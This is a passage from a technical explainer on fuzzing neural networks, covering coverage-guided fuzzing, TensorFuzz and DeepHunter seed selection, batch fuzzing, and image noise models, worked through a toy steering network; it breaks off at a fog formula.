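# Fuzzing deep learning systems for fault-triggering inputs

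## What it means to fuzz a deep learning system

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing in which a program called a fuzzer generates inputs or changes existing ones, runs the system under test on them, and uses the results to choose the next inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) defines a deep learning system as any software with at least one deep neural network. This definition covers image classifiers, malware detectors and the steering models of self-driving cars. To fuzz such a system, a tester usually starts from an input that the network handles correctly (a seed), adds noise, blur or fog to it or rotates it, and looks for changed versions that the network gets wrong.

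A deep learning network learns its rules from data, and developers influence those rules only indirectly, through their choice of data and the network's design. So nobody can simply list the inputs that will make the network fail, or the internal states that accompany those failures. A fuzzer can search for them, but it needs instructions, and methods differ considerably in how many of these a developer still has to supply.

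By February 2026 researchers had published at least 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems, including four in 2018 and 29 in 2025. Of the 125, 59 test trained models, 13 test whole applications such as driving systems, and one tests both. The other 52 test the libraries and compilers that run networks. These are conventional code, and testing them is a separate subject.

### Fuzzing ordinary software

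Fuzzing goes back to *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989). One of the three was working from home over a dial-up connection during a storm, and rain on the line kept inserting stray characters into the commands. They were surprised that these characters crashed standard UNIX programs, so they wrote a program called fuzz that outputs random characters. They used it to test 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of UNIX. Depending on the version, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung.

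A test could end in a crash, a hang or a normal exit, and Miller and colleagues did not check whether the output was right after a normal exit. They admitted that this was a coarse notion of correctness, but it made the method very easy to apply, because nobody had to know what a program ought to print when fed 100,000 random characters. This is also much of the reason fuzzing has lasted. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, was fuzzing 1,311 projects in September 2025 and has helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs since 2016, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). Google now has AI agents that read code for flaws, but *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) defends keeping fuzzing alongside them because the agents raise many false alarms and the fuzzer raises almost none.

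Most purely random input fails the first check a program makes, so the code behind that check never runs. In 2013 Michał Zalewski released american fuzzy lop, or AFL, which adds instructions to the program under test to record which jumps between blocks of code each run takes. *Registered Report* (2022), a study of AFL's design, describes it as the tool that most later fuzzing research set out to improve. According to Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop*, the fuzzer takes a file from a queue, mutates it many times, and adds to the queue any mutated file that triggers a jump no earlier file had triggered. This is called coverage-guided fuzzing, and it keeps inputs that reach new code even if they have not caused a failure.

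Zalewski's blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) shows how code coverage can guide a fuzzer. Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and a program that expects a JPEG image. The program rejected the file. When AFL changed the first byte to the one that starts every JPEG, the program took a slightly different path before rejecting the file again, so AFL kept that version. Changing the second byte to the right value took the program further. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had built a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, with no information about the JPEG format. Each correct guess made the program run a little more code, which was enough to guide the search. AFL gets stuck when a program compares a whole password in one step, because a partly correct guess doesn't reach any new code.

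Code coverage is a useful measure when fuzzing ordinary programs. Shirai and colleagues cite benchmark work on C programs that found a strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieves and the number of bugs it finds. Testers can also use low coverage to decide where to look for bugs. In December 2024, a security researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that GStreamer's code coverage was around 19% in the public statistics, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2.

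### A network small enough to work by hand

Neural networks take this guidance away, and a very small one is enough to see how.

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is called the neuron's activation. One common activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Another, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, it turns a sum of −2.0 into an activation of about 0.12. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

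Suppose a toy steering network reads two numbers from a road image: x₁, the brightness of the left half, and x₂, the brightness of the right half, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

z = h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5

The output z is a logit, the raw score a network computes before anything converts it into a probability. If z is positive the car steers left, otherwise right. (A classifier with many classes has one logit for each and picks the class with the largest. Google reserves the word "deep" for networks with more than one hidden layer, so this one is shallow, but the arithmetic is of the same kind.)

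Now let it rain. To keep the sums easy, say that rain of density θ darkens both halves of the image by θ.

| Rain θ | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Logit z | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | left |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.02 | right |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | right |

As long as both hidden neurons are above zero, the three formulas reduce to z = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.5. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is then (3, 1), so brightening the left half by 0.01 raises z by 0.03, and brightening the right half by the same amount raises it by 0.01. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for a fixed input, whereas a fuzzer with access to the network's internals keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to decide how to change the input. With this gradient, rain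 lowers z by 4θ, so the steering flips at θ = 0.075.

The inputs at which the output flips form the decision boundary. Here it is the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 2.5, with a bend wherever a hidden neuron drops to zero. In a real image classifier, the boundary lies in a space with thousands of dimensions, so testers search for it because they can't draw it.

Pei and colleagues found a failure similar to the toy example's in a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. The network correctly turned left on one road image, but on a slightly darker version of the same image it turned right, into the guardrail.

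### Why code coverage says little about a network

A program that computes the table multiplies inputs by weights, applies ReLU, multiplies again and returns z. It runs the same lines of code for every row. If the programmer wrote ReLU as an if-statement, the fuzzer would have branches to count, but all the neurons would share the same two. Only the last row would take both branches, one for h₁ and the other for h₂.

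*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) makes the general argument. A basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by an operation on each element. The underlying software may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the network's architecture fixes before any input arrives. Different images therefore often take the same path through the code and still produce very different behaviour. When AFL runs on such a program, the first image will cover most of the reachable code. Later images reach little new code, so the fuzzer has little basis for keeping one over another and lacks the intermediate steps that led from "hello" to a JPEG.

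Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks and recorded which lines of the Python code ran. Every line ran in all fifteen cases. Over the same inputs, they counted the neurons whose output rose above 0.75 at least once (on a scale from 0 to 1). This share ranged from 0.3% in one classifier of everyday photographs to 33.1% in one classifier of handwritten digits. The experiment shows that code coverage saturates almost at once, but not that counting neurons is a good replacement. The percentages also depend on the chosen threshold of 0.75, and a lower one would have raised them.

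The numbers do differ from row to row in the table. The activation h₂ falls from 0.20 to 0, and the logit falls with it. To measure progress on a network, a fuzzer has to use values like these.

### What counts as a fault

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, give a definition that fits most of this literature. Let M be the network, I a clean input, and E(θ) a noise model, meaning a rule that perturbs an input with a strength set by θ, such as the size of raindrops. The network has a fault whenever

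M(I + E(θ)) ≠ M(I)

for some θ within a given range. For the toy network M(I) is "left", and at θ = 0.08 the output is "right", so that is a fault. The rainy image is a fault-triggering input.

Huang and colleagues write "fault" rather than "failure" because they test only the network, not the product around it. In driving systems such as Autoware and Apollo, the networks are intermediate components, and other software processes their output further. A wrong output may end in a collision, or the rest of the system may keep it from causing harm, and testing the network alone cannot show which will happen.

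Software engineers normally use "fault" for a defect in the code and treat the wrong output as its symptom, but in this field the wrong output is itself the fault. When a paper reports thousands of faults, the number is therefore usually a count of inputs, many of which may share one cause.

The definition also compares the network's answer on the noisy image with its answer on the clean image, not with the correct answer. If the network misread the clean image and the rain happens to push it to the right answer, the inequality still holds and the case counts as a fault. A changed answer also counts as a fault when the rain is so heavy that no human driver could see the road. The inequality implies a wrong answer only if the clean answer is right and the noise leaves the right answer unchanged. The formula includes neither condition, so testers have to ensure both separately by picking good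 seeds and sensible limits on θ.

### What a developer may have to specify

The three choices are which noise to allow, which outputs count as wrong, and which internal states are worth reaching. They are easy to overlook in ordinary fuzzing because the answers are usually obvious. Miller and colleagues could send any characters they liked, since a utility ought to survive all of them, and they counted a crash or a hang as wrong. AFL later took the states worth reaching to be the jumps in the program, which a compiler can mark automatically. Little of this carries over to neural networks. Random pixels do not produce an image of a road, and the program running a network terminates normally even when the network steers a car into a guardrail.

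The rainy road example shows that these choices are separate. Suppose the developer allows rain up to θ = 0.10, counts a flip between left and right as wrong, and wants tests that bring each hidden neuron's output down to zero. Faults begin at θ = 0.075.

If the developer lowers the cap on rain to 0.05 and changes nothing else, there are no faults left to find, although the network is as fragile as before. If the developer instead keeps the cap at 0.10 but counts any change in the logit of more than 0.1 as wrong, faults now begin at θ = 0.025, in the same network under the same rain. One might use such a threshold for a steering angle, where tiny differences are harmless and large ones are not.

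An input can also trigger a fault without reaching the target internal state, or reach that state without triggering a fault. Under the original target, rain of 0.08 produces a fault while h₂ is still at 0.04, which does not meet the target. If the developer asks only that each neuron fall below 0.15, rain of 0.05 meets the target for h₂ and the car still steers left. Only experiments can show whether such states are a useful guide to faults.

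The value of h₁ stays at 0.40 in every row because it depends on the difference between the two halves, and this kind of rain darkens both equally. No amount of this rain will meet the target for h₁. A developer can make the three choices separately, but the noise still limits which states the search can reach.

Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz has the same division in its code. One component mutates inputs, another checks whether the network has reached the state the user is looking for, such as an erroneous one, and a third determines whether a set of activations is new. DeepXplore requires a user-set threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. Huang and colleagues object to settings like this threshold, arguing that choosing activations by hand is tedious and error-prone because nobody knows beforehand which ones go with faults. They built Themis to search without preset activation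 targets.

A method described as working "without developer-specified targets" only frees the developer from choosing which internal states to target. Themis still takes the noise model E(θ) as an input, listed in its algorithm as "User-specified perturbation", and still counts any output that differs from the clean one as a fault. If the developer caps the rain at 0.05, Themis will find no faults in the toy network either.

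## The fuzzing loop: choosing, changing and keeping inputs

A fuzzer for neural networks repeats the same few steps as AFL, with different rules inside each step. In pseudocode:

```
queue    ← seeds that the network gets right
failures ← empty list

repeat until the budget runs out:
    x  ← choose an input from queue
    x′ ← mutate x, within set limits
    run the network on x′ to get output y and activations a
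    if y is wrong:
        add x′ to failures
    else if a is new:
        add x′ to queue
```

MindArmour, a security library for the deep learning framework MindSpore, uses nearly the same loop. In MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design*, the user provides a dataset to draw seeds from, a trained model and a configuration. On each pass, the library takes a seed, randomly picks a mutation such as a rotation, a blur or an adversarial attack, and makes several variants. A variant goes back into the queue only if the model still classifies it correctly and it raises a measure of coverage.

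The last two lines of the pseudocode distinguish this loop from random testing. The toy steering network turns the wrong way once rain darkens the image by more than 0.075. Suppose that one mutation can add at most 0.05 of rain, and that the developer caps the total at 0.10. No single mutation of the clean image can then cause a fault. But adding 0.05 of rain changes the two hidden activations from (0.40, 0.20) to (0.40, 0.10). If the fuzzer counts these activations as new, it keeps the image even though the car still steers left. A second mutation can then raise the rain to 0.08, which makes the car turn right. If the fuzzer had discarded the first rainy image, every mutation would have started from the clean image and none could have triggered the fault.

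Every input a fuzzer finds descends from a seed, so the initial seeds in the first line of the pseudocode matter too. *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares ways of choosing seeds on seven testing tools and finds that the choice greatly affects the results. According to the companion page *Time cost of seed selection*, using more seeds can raise the number of unique errors, but past a certain number, adding more hardly raises coverage.

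Tools also differ in what they do with an input that has already failed. The pseudocode follows DeepHunter, a 2019 fuzzer described below, which doesn't keep failing inputs for further mutation. TensorFuzz checks for failure and novelty separately, so it can record an input as a failure and also keep it for mutation, which can produce more failures like it. This difference affects how to interpret the failure totals that papers report.

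### How TensorFuzz chooses and keeps inputs

As far as Odena and Goodfellow knew, TensorFuzz (2018) was the first coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks. It starts from at least one seed and produces only inputs that the network could accept. Images must have the right size and pixel range, and text may contain only characters from the training data.

To choose the next input to mutate, TensorFuzz favours recent additions to the queue. At time t it picks the stored input c_k, which it added at time t_k, with probability

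p(c_k, t) = e^(t_k − t) / Σ_j e^(t_j − t)

The current time t cancels out of the fraction, so only differences in age affect the choice. If inputs joined the queue one unit of time apart, the newest would get about 63% of the picks, the one before it 23%, and the newest three together 95%. The fuzzer would choose an input ten units older than the newest about once in 35,000 picks. How strongly the rule favours recent inputs in practice depends on the unit of time, which the formula doesn't specify. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that a recent input is more likely to lead to further new behaviour, and that this advantage fades. Choosing uniformly at random also worked acceptably in their tests, but they found the exponential rule faster.

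TensorFuzz mutates images by adding white noise with a variance that the user sets. In a stricter version, the user also limits the L∞ distance from the original seed, which is the largest change to any single pixel. This limit applies to the whole chain of mutations, so many small changes can't add up to one that exceeds it. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces one random character at a time.

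The more original part of TensorFuzz is its test for novelty, which treats an input's activations as a point in space and finds the nearest point already stored. If the distance between them is greater than a threshold L, the fuzzer stores the new point and adds the input to the queue. If any new set of activations counted as new coverage, almost every input would qualify and the fuzzer would get no guidance.

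Suppose the fuzzer tracks two neurons, has stored the activation vectors (0, 0) and (3, 4), and uses a distance threshold of L = 2. A mutated input with activations (1, 1) is √2 ≈ 1.41 from its nearest neighbour, (0, 0), so the fuzzer drops it. Another with activations (6, 4) is 3 from its nearest neighbour, (3, 4), so the fuzzer keeps it.

Which inputs the fuzzer keeps also depends on the order in which they arrive, so two runs on the same network can end up with different queues. If an input with activations (5, 3) arrives next, the fuzzer drops it because it is only 1.41 from the newly stored (6, 4). If it had arrived before (6, 4), its nearest neighbour would have been (3, 4), at a distance of 2.24, and the fuzzer would have kept it and then dropped (6, 4).

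With this design, the developer does not have to list ranges or patterns of activations in advance, but must still set L, which can determine whether the search succeeds. In the toy network, the first rainy image moves the hidden activations by 0.10. With L = 0.08, the fuzzer keeps that image and can go on to find the fault, but with L = 0.12 it discards the image and never finds the fault. The developer must also choose which activations to track. Odena and Goodfellow say this choice should be tuned empirically, and report that tracking only the logits, or the layer just before them, often gave good results.

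### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow tried the fuzzer on three problems, each with a different check for a wrong output.

The first TensorFuzz experiment looked for numerical errors. A computer returns the value "not a number", or NaN, when a calculation has no valid result, and a network may do this only on very rare inputs. The experiment used a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with a deliberately badly written loss function that made such errors possible. The classifier reached 98% validation accuracy, and no MNIST image triggered a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that triggered one in each of its ten runs. A random search of 100,000 samples, also repeated ten times, never found one. Searching with gradients is awkward here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

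A NaN is as easy to recognize as a crash, so this experiment avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as wrong. One objection is that the bug was planted. For the 2019 conference version, the team added property-based testing, in which a developer states a property that a function should satisfy and the system generates inputs to test it. They used it to find broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories, which partly answers the objection.

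The next problem was quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then reduced the numbers to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched around individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 70% of the images tried, it found an altered image on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

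The limit of 0.4 was meant to keep the digits recognisable, so that any disagreement would be about an image with a definite answer. The limit is generous, because if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as they often do for MNIST, every pixel could change by 40% of its range. A stricter limit might well have produced a figure below 70%.

For the last experiment, they trained a small language model on Shakespeare to predict text one character at a time. The fuzzer mutated the opening string and used the network's hidden state after reading that string as its coverage signal. It looked for outputs that repeated a word too many times in a row or contained any of ten blacklisted words. TensorFuzz and random search ran for 24 hours each, and both produced repeated words. TensorFuzz got the model to output six of the ten blacklisted words, and random search only one. Each method ran only once, so some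 of that gap could be luck, but the experiment shows the loop working on text with almost no change except to the mutations and the check.

In all three cases, coverage guidance was compared with random search and clearly did better on the rarer errors. None of them tested whether favouring recent inputs helped.

### DeepHunter's answer to the same choice

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) combined recency with diversity when choosing seeds in *DeepHunter*, and found that diversity generally mattered more for both raising coverage and finding defects.

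Their main rule lowers an input's chance of selection each time the fuzzer uses it. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, a recent comparison of fuzzing set-ups, write it as

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ, as long as g(s) < (1 − p_min) × γ

P(s) = p_min after that

where g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has mutated the input s, γ controls how quickly the probability falls, and p_min is a floor. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, for example, a fresh input has probability 1. After five uses that drops to 0.75, and from the eighteenth use on it stays at 0.1. So a new input still gets attention at first, but it can't crowd out the rest of the queue for long, and the fuzzer never abandons an old input completely.

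DeepHunter also limits how far an image may differ from its seed. Four of its eight image mutations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four change the geometry (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). A chain of mutations may include any number of pixel changes but at most one geometric change. Xie, Chen and colleagues explain in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* that repeated geometric changes tend to produce invalid images. For example, twelve rotations of 15 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, so a network that answers "9" is correct. With these limits, up to 98% of the generated tests kept the meaning of their seed, according to the *DeepHunter* paper.

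In the tool paper, Xie and colleagues compared five versions of the search on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. Each started from 500 correctly classified images and ran for 2,000 iterations. All but the unguided version used neuron coverage (the share of neurons that have passed an activation threshold at least once) to decide which inputs to keep.

| How the fuzzer chose inputs | Errors found |
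|---|---|
| Less often the more it had used them (DeepHunter) | 2,096 |
| Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's recency rule | 680 |
| DeepTest's recency rule | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage guidance | 390 |

DeepTest is an earlier tool for testing driving networks. The top two rows differ greatly from the rest, but DeepHunter's rule differs from a plain uniform choice by only 3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from not favouring the newest inputs, and a developer could get nearly all of it with uniform choice, which has no parameters to set.

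This seems to conflict with TensorFuzz's own tests, in which the recency rule was faster than a uniform choice. The two teams' different goals may explain this. A fuzzer needs only one success to expose a NaN, so it makes sense to follow a single promising line of mutations as far as it goes. Xie and colleagues counted every misclassified image, and a fuzzer finds more of those by spreading its effort over many seeds, since some will lie close to a decision boundary.

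These results are from 2019 and cover small networks, but DeepHunter's rule has remained a standard baseline. Later studies have examined how evenly it spreads the effort.

### How many seeds lead to a failure

Vekariya and colleagues tested every combination of seven coverage criteria and three seed-selection strategies on four image datasets, for 84 set-ups in total. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They started from every test image that the network classified correctly, from 7,400 images for CIFAR-100 to 24,166 for SVHN, whereas earlier studies had usually started from a random subset of the test data. Each run lasted 15,000 iterations and used mutations such as fog, rain, blur and brightness changes.

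Two of the strategies were DeepHunter's and TensorFuzz's. The researchers' own, which they call equalised sampling, goes through the queue and skips any input whose parent seed the fuzzer has already mutated more than 100 times. They then measured "seed queue utilisation", the share of the original seeds that led to at least one failure:

| Strategy | Average share of seeds that led to a failure |
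|---|---|
| Equalised sampling | 77.58% |
| DeepHunter | 64.61% |
| TensorFuzz | 6.99% |

The choice of coverage criterion made almost no difference to these figures.

Vekariya and colleagues' figure for TensorFuzz comes from a different selection rule than the exponential formula in the 2018 paper. Their version picks at random from six inputs, the last five in the queue and one from anywhere in it, so only about one pick in six can be an older input. That is about 2,500 picks over 15,000 iterations, so on SVHN this strategy could hardly have used more than a tenth of the 24,166 seeds, whatever the network. It used less than 4.1%. The exponential formula has no slot for an input from anywhere in the queue, so it might do even worse.

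The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On CIFAR-100, equalised sampling used up to 99.40% of the seeds. On GTSRB it reached 83.10%, against 65.00% for DeepHunter. On SVHN the two were nearly equal, at 48.82% and 48.10%. The researchers suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage under any strategy. The number of iterations may instead explain the similar results. If the fuzzer picks one seed per iteration, as their description implies, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds. Both strategies would have been close to that limit, and a longer run might have separated them.

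The limit of 100 probably matters less than the method's name suggests. Vekariya and colleagues varied it from 50 to 250, and the share of seeds used changed by only about one percentage point. They conclude that the important thing is to have some limit. But a limit of 100 guarantees only that 15,000 picks fall on about 150 different seeds, or 2% of the CIFAR-100 pool. Most of the increase from there to 99% must come from taking inputs from the queue in turn. If so, the result resembles that of the 2019 experiment, where choosing uniformly worked nearly as well as DeepHunter's formula.

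High seed use means that the failures come from many different starting images, not that the network has many different defects. Vekariya and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic rather than a goal. It is most useful as a warning, since a developer who has paid for thousands of carefully labelled images would want to know that the fuzzer has ignored 93% of them. The warning also matters in practice because retraining on the failures from TensorFuzz's narrow selection gave the poorest results of the three strategies.

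### Running many searches at once

The loop at the top of this section handles one mutated input at a time, which leaves most of a modern graphics processor's capacity unused. The processor can run a batch of inputs through a network in little more time than it needs for one. TensorFuzz already ran the network on batches, but it still mutated inputs and updated coverage outside that batched computation.

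*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) runs the whole loop in batches. Each batch contains specifications, each of which pairs a range of allowed inputs with a property that the output must have, usually that the predicted class stays the same. The range gives each number in the input, such as each pixel value, a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Zhang and Sui add a fixed layer before the network to push stray values back inside their bounds, and another after it to check the property. A single forward pass then tests one mutated input for each specification in the batch, up to 199 in their experiments.

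They also changed how far a mutation moves. Many fuzzers use one fixed step for every part of the input, and Zhang and Sui derive the step from the bounds instead:

step = s × (u − l)

If one input value can vary between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 0.5, setting s = 0.1 gives steps of 1 and 0.05, so either value can cross its range in ten steps. A fixed step of 0.01 would need 1,000 steps for the first and 50 for the second. The fuzzer also increases s as it returns to the same seed, from 0.1 to 0.19 at the second visit, so its steps get larger. A simpler variant uses one step for all values, based on the average range.

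The fuzzer uses gradients to choose the direction of a mutation half of the time, on average. Otherwise it adds random noise or pushes values towards their bounds. It picks seeds in proportion to their scores. A mutated input scores 100 points for violating its specification and 10 for activating a neuron that no earlier input had activated.

The comparison covered more than 400 specifications on three image benchmarks. The baseline was a sequential loop with a fixed step, which Zhang and Sui wrote in the style of DeepHunter. Throughput is the number of mutated inputs per second.

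| Benchmark | Throughput, sequential | Throughput, batch | Violations, sequential | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

Batching raised throughput by a factor of 5 to 40, and the number of violations by a factor of about 4 on two benchmarks and 1.5 on the third. The sequential loop had more time, because it was allowed 60 seconds for each specification, while the batch loop was allowed 60 seconds for a whole group.

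Nearly all of the improvement comes from batching. Giving each input value its own step, instead of one shared step, produced only 2 to 3% more violations on traffic signs and CIFAR-100 and 9% more on TinyImageNet. Separate steps helped more when s was very small, producing 38% more violations on TinyImageNet at s = 0.05.

I would not read the violation counts as a measure of how much the fuzzer learned about these networks.

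The traffic-sign benchmark has about 45 specifications, so 75,208 violations average roughly 1,700 each. The fuzzer puts every violating input back in the queue with a high score and mutates it again, which is bound to produce many near-copies. In the same 60 seconds, the fuzzer found more violations per specification with a batch of 10 than with a batch of 50, because the smaller batch let it refine each search more often.

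The speed-up is relative to the researchers' own sequential loop. They did not run TensorFuzz, whose code nobody has maintained since 2019, so the gain over a fuzzer that already batches part of its work is unknown. The sequential loop recorded its first violation just after 60 seconds on all three benchmarks, which is when its first run would have ended, so these times may reflect when the program logged the violations rather than when it found them.

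Batch fuzzing makes the search much faster, but the developer must specify more than with TensorFuzz. Each seed needs a lower and an upper bound for every input value, or a single radius from which the program computes the bounds. Each seed also needs an output property, which in these experiments requires a correct label. All the specifications in a batch must concern the same network. The developer still sets the activation threshold for neuron coverage, which was 0.1 here.

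Bounds of this kind also describe weather poorly, because separate bounds on each value can't require the values to change together. In the toy network, rain darkens both halves of the road image equally. If the developer lets each half vary by 0.08, the fuzzer may darken the left half and brighten the right, which that rain could not do. Vekariya and colleagues instead dropped strict limits on pixel changes and used fog, rain and blur, which alter the whole image at once. They then had to rely on the mutations themselves to keep the images realistic.

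## Noise models: how perturbed inputs are made

Every mutation in the fuzzing loop comes from a noise model E(θ). The search can reach exactly the versions of a seed that E produces for θ in the allowed range. Huang and colleagues give the range of real raindrop sizes as an example.

In the toy steering network, suppose the developer allows rain up to θ = 0.05, at which the car still steers left. A lorry casts a shadow over the left half of the road, which lowers x₁ from 0.80 to 0.68 and leaves x₂ at 0.40. The hidden activations become 0.28 and 0.08, the logit becomes 0.28 + 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.06, and the car turns right. The fuzzer cannot find this fault because its rain always darkens both halves equally.

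Gaps like this are common in working tools. For example, the fuzzer in MindSpore's documentation offers four geometric changes, four pixel-value changes and three adversarial attacks, but no weather effects.

Testing a model with one corruption usually gives only limited information about how it will handle another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, checked whether pairs of corruptions hurt the same models. Of 253 pairs, seven had correlations between 0.80 and 0.90, and only one, the unexpected pair of lens flare and haze, had a correlation above 0.90.

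A longer list of perturbations helps, although it is still written in advance. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compiled 38 kinds of perturbation in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* by ranking 2,943 search results and reading down the ranking until ten studies in a row added nothing new.

The plus sign in I + E(θ) is loose notation. Rotation moves pixels without adding anything to them, and the amount of light that fog adds to a pixel depends on the pixel's original value. It is safer to read the expression as "E applied to I with strength θ".

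### Noise on individual pixels

The simplest noise model, used in TensorFuzz, changes an image's pixels but limits the largest change to any pixel, measured by L∞. Two other common measures of change are L0, which counts the changed pixels, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) reports that DeepHunter limits both L0 and L∞.

A bound like this allows very different kinds of noise. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel has magnitude 0.01, and every pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.01. If every change has the sign that lowers the logit, it falls by 1, a hundred times as much. An attacker, or a fuzzer with access to gradients, can look for changes that all lower the logit. *Are Adversarial Robustness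 and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The L∞ bound sets the same limit on the change to every pixel, but a change that is invisible in gravel can be obvious in a clear sky. In *TAEFuzz*, Ji, Huang and colleagues show examples of attacks that leave visible artefacts in smooth areas for this reason. Their tool sets the size of each pixel's change according to the pixels around it.

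The *CAGFuzz* paper makes a broader objection, that limits on pixel changes cannot guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. CAGFuzz makes a slightly different copy of an image by using one generative network to translate it into another style and a second to translate it back. It then runs both versions through VGG-19, an image classifier, and keeps the copy if the cosine similarity between their features is above 0.9. This may well track meaning better than pixel limits do, but it still depends on a chosen threshold and on another neural network, which can make mistakes.

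### Blur, brightness, rotation and shear

These mutations take an image and usually one number. In the table, x is a pixel's value and (u, v) is its position measured from the centre of the image.

| Mutation | What it does | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Replaces x with x + b | Bright areas all turn white |
| Blur | Replaces x with an average over nearby pixels | Small objects disappear |
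| Rotation by φ | Moves (u, v) to (u cos φ − v sin φ, u sin φ + v cos φ) | The right answer may change |
| Shear by k | Moves (u, v) to (u + kv, v) | Parts of the scene leave the frame |

Changing an image's brightness or blurring it leaves objects where they were, so the old labels still fit as long as a person can see the objects. Geometric changes are more likely to invalidate the labels. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded rotation, shear and reflection from their driving tests because these can distort an image so much that even a human could not give a valid driving command. They excluded all geometric changes from a second task, in which the network labels every pixel, because the correct labels would have had to move with the image.

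This avoids many false alarms, but it also excludes some realistic inputs. A loose camera bracket can tilt the picture by a few degrees, and a fuzzer that never rotates images will not test for that. Allowing only small rotations would have covered this case.

### ImageNet-C and the standard corruptions

Many of the corruptions in this field go back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

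- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. To score a network f on a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E over the severities s and divide by those of AlexNet, an older network:

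CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

ResNet-50 scored 66% on fog, meaning its error rate was 66% of AlexNet's. On clean images the ratio was 55% (23.9% against 43.5%), so ResNet-50's relative lead was smaller in fog. Its average score over all 15 corruptions was 76.7%.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, is closer to fuzzing. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames. In some, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often the network's prediction changes from one frame to the next. The count doesn't depend on the correct label, and neither does the definition of a fault in *Themis*.

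ImageNet-C has only fixed severities, whereas a fuzzer can try strengths in between and combine several corruptions. A fuzzer that copies the benchmark's list of corruptions will also inherit its gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusion, translation or rotation. It also has no rain, and its fog is a random cloud texture drawn with the diamond-square algorithm. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that such effects are algorithmic stress tests, whereas driving research usually models fog from the scene's depth and lighting.

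### Fog from a formula

The standard model of daytime fog works on each pixel separately:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

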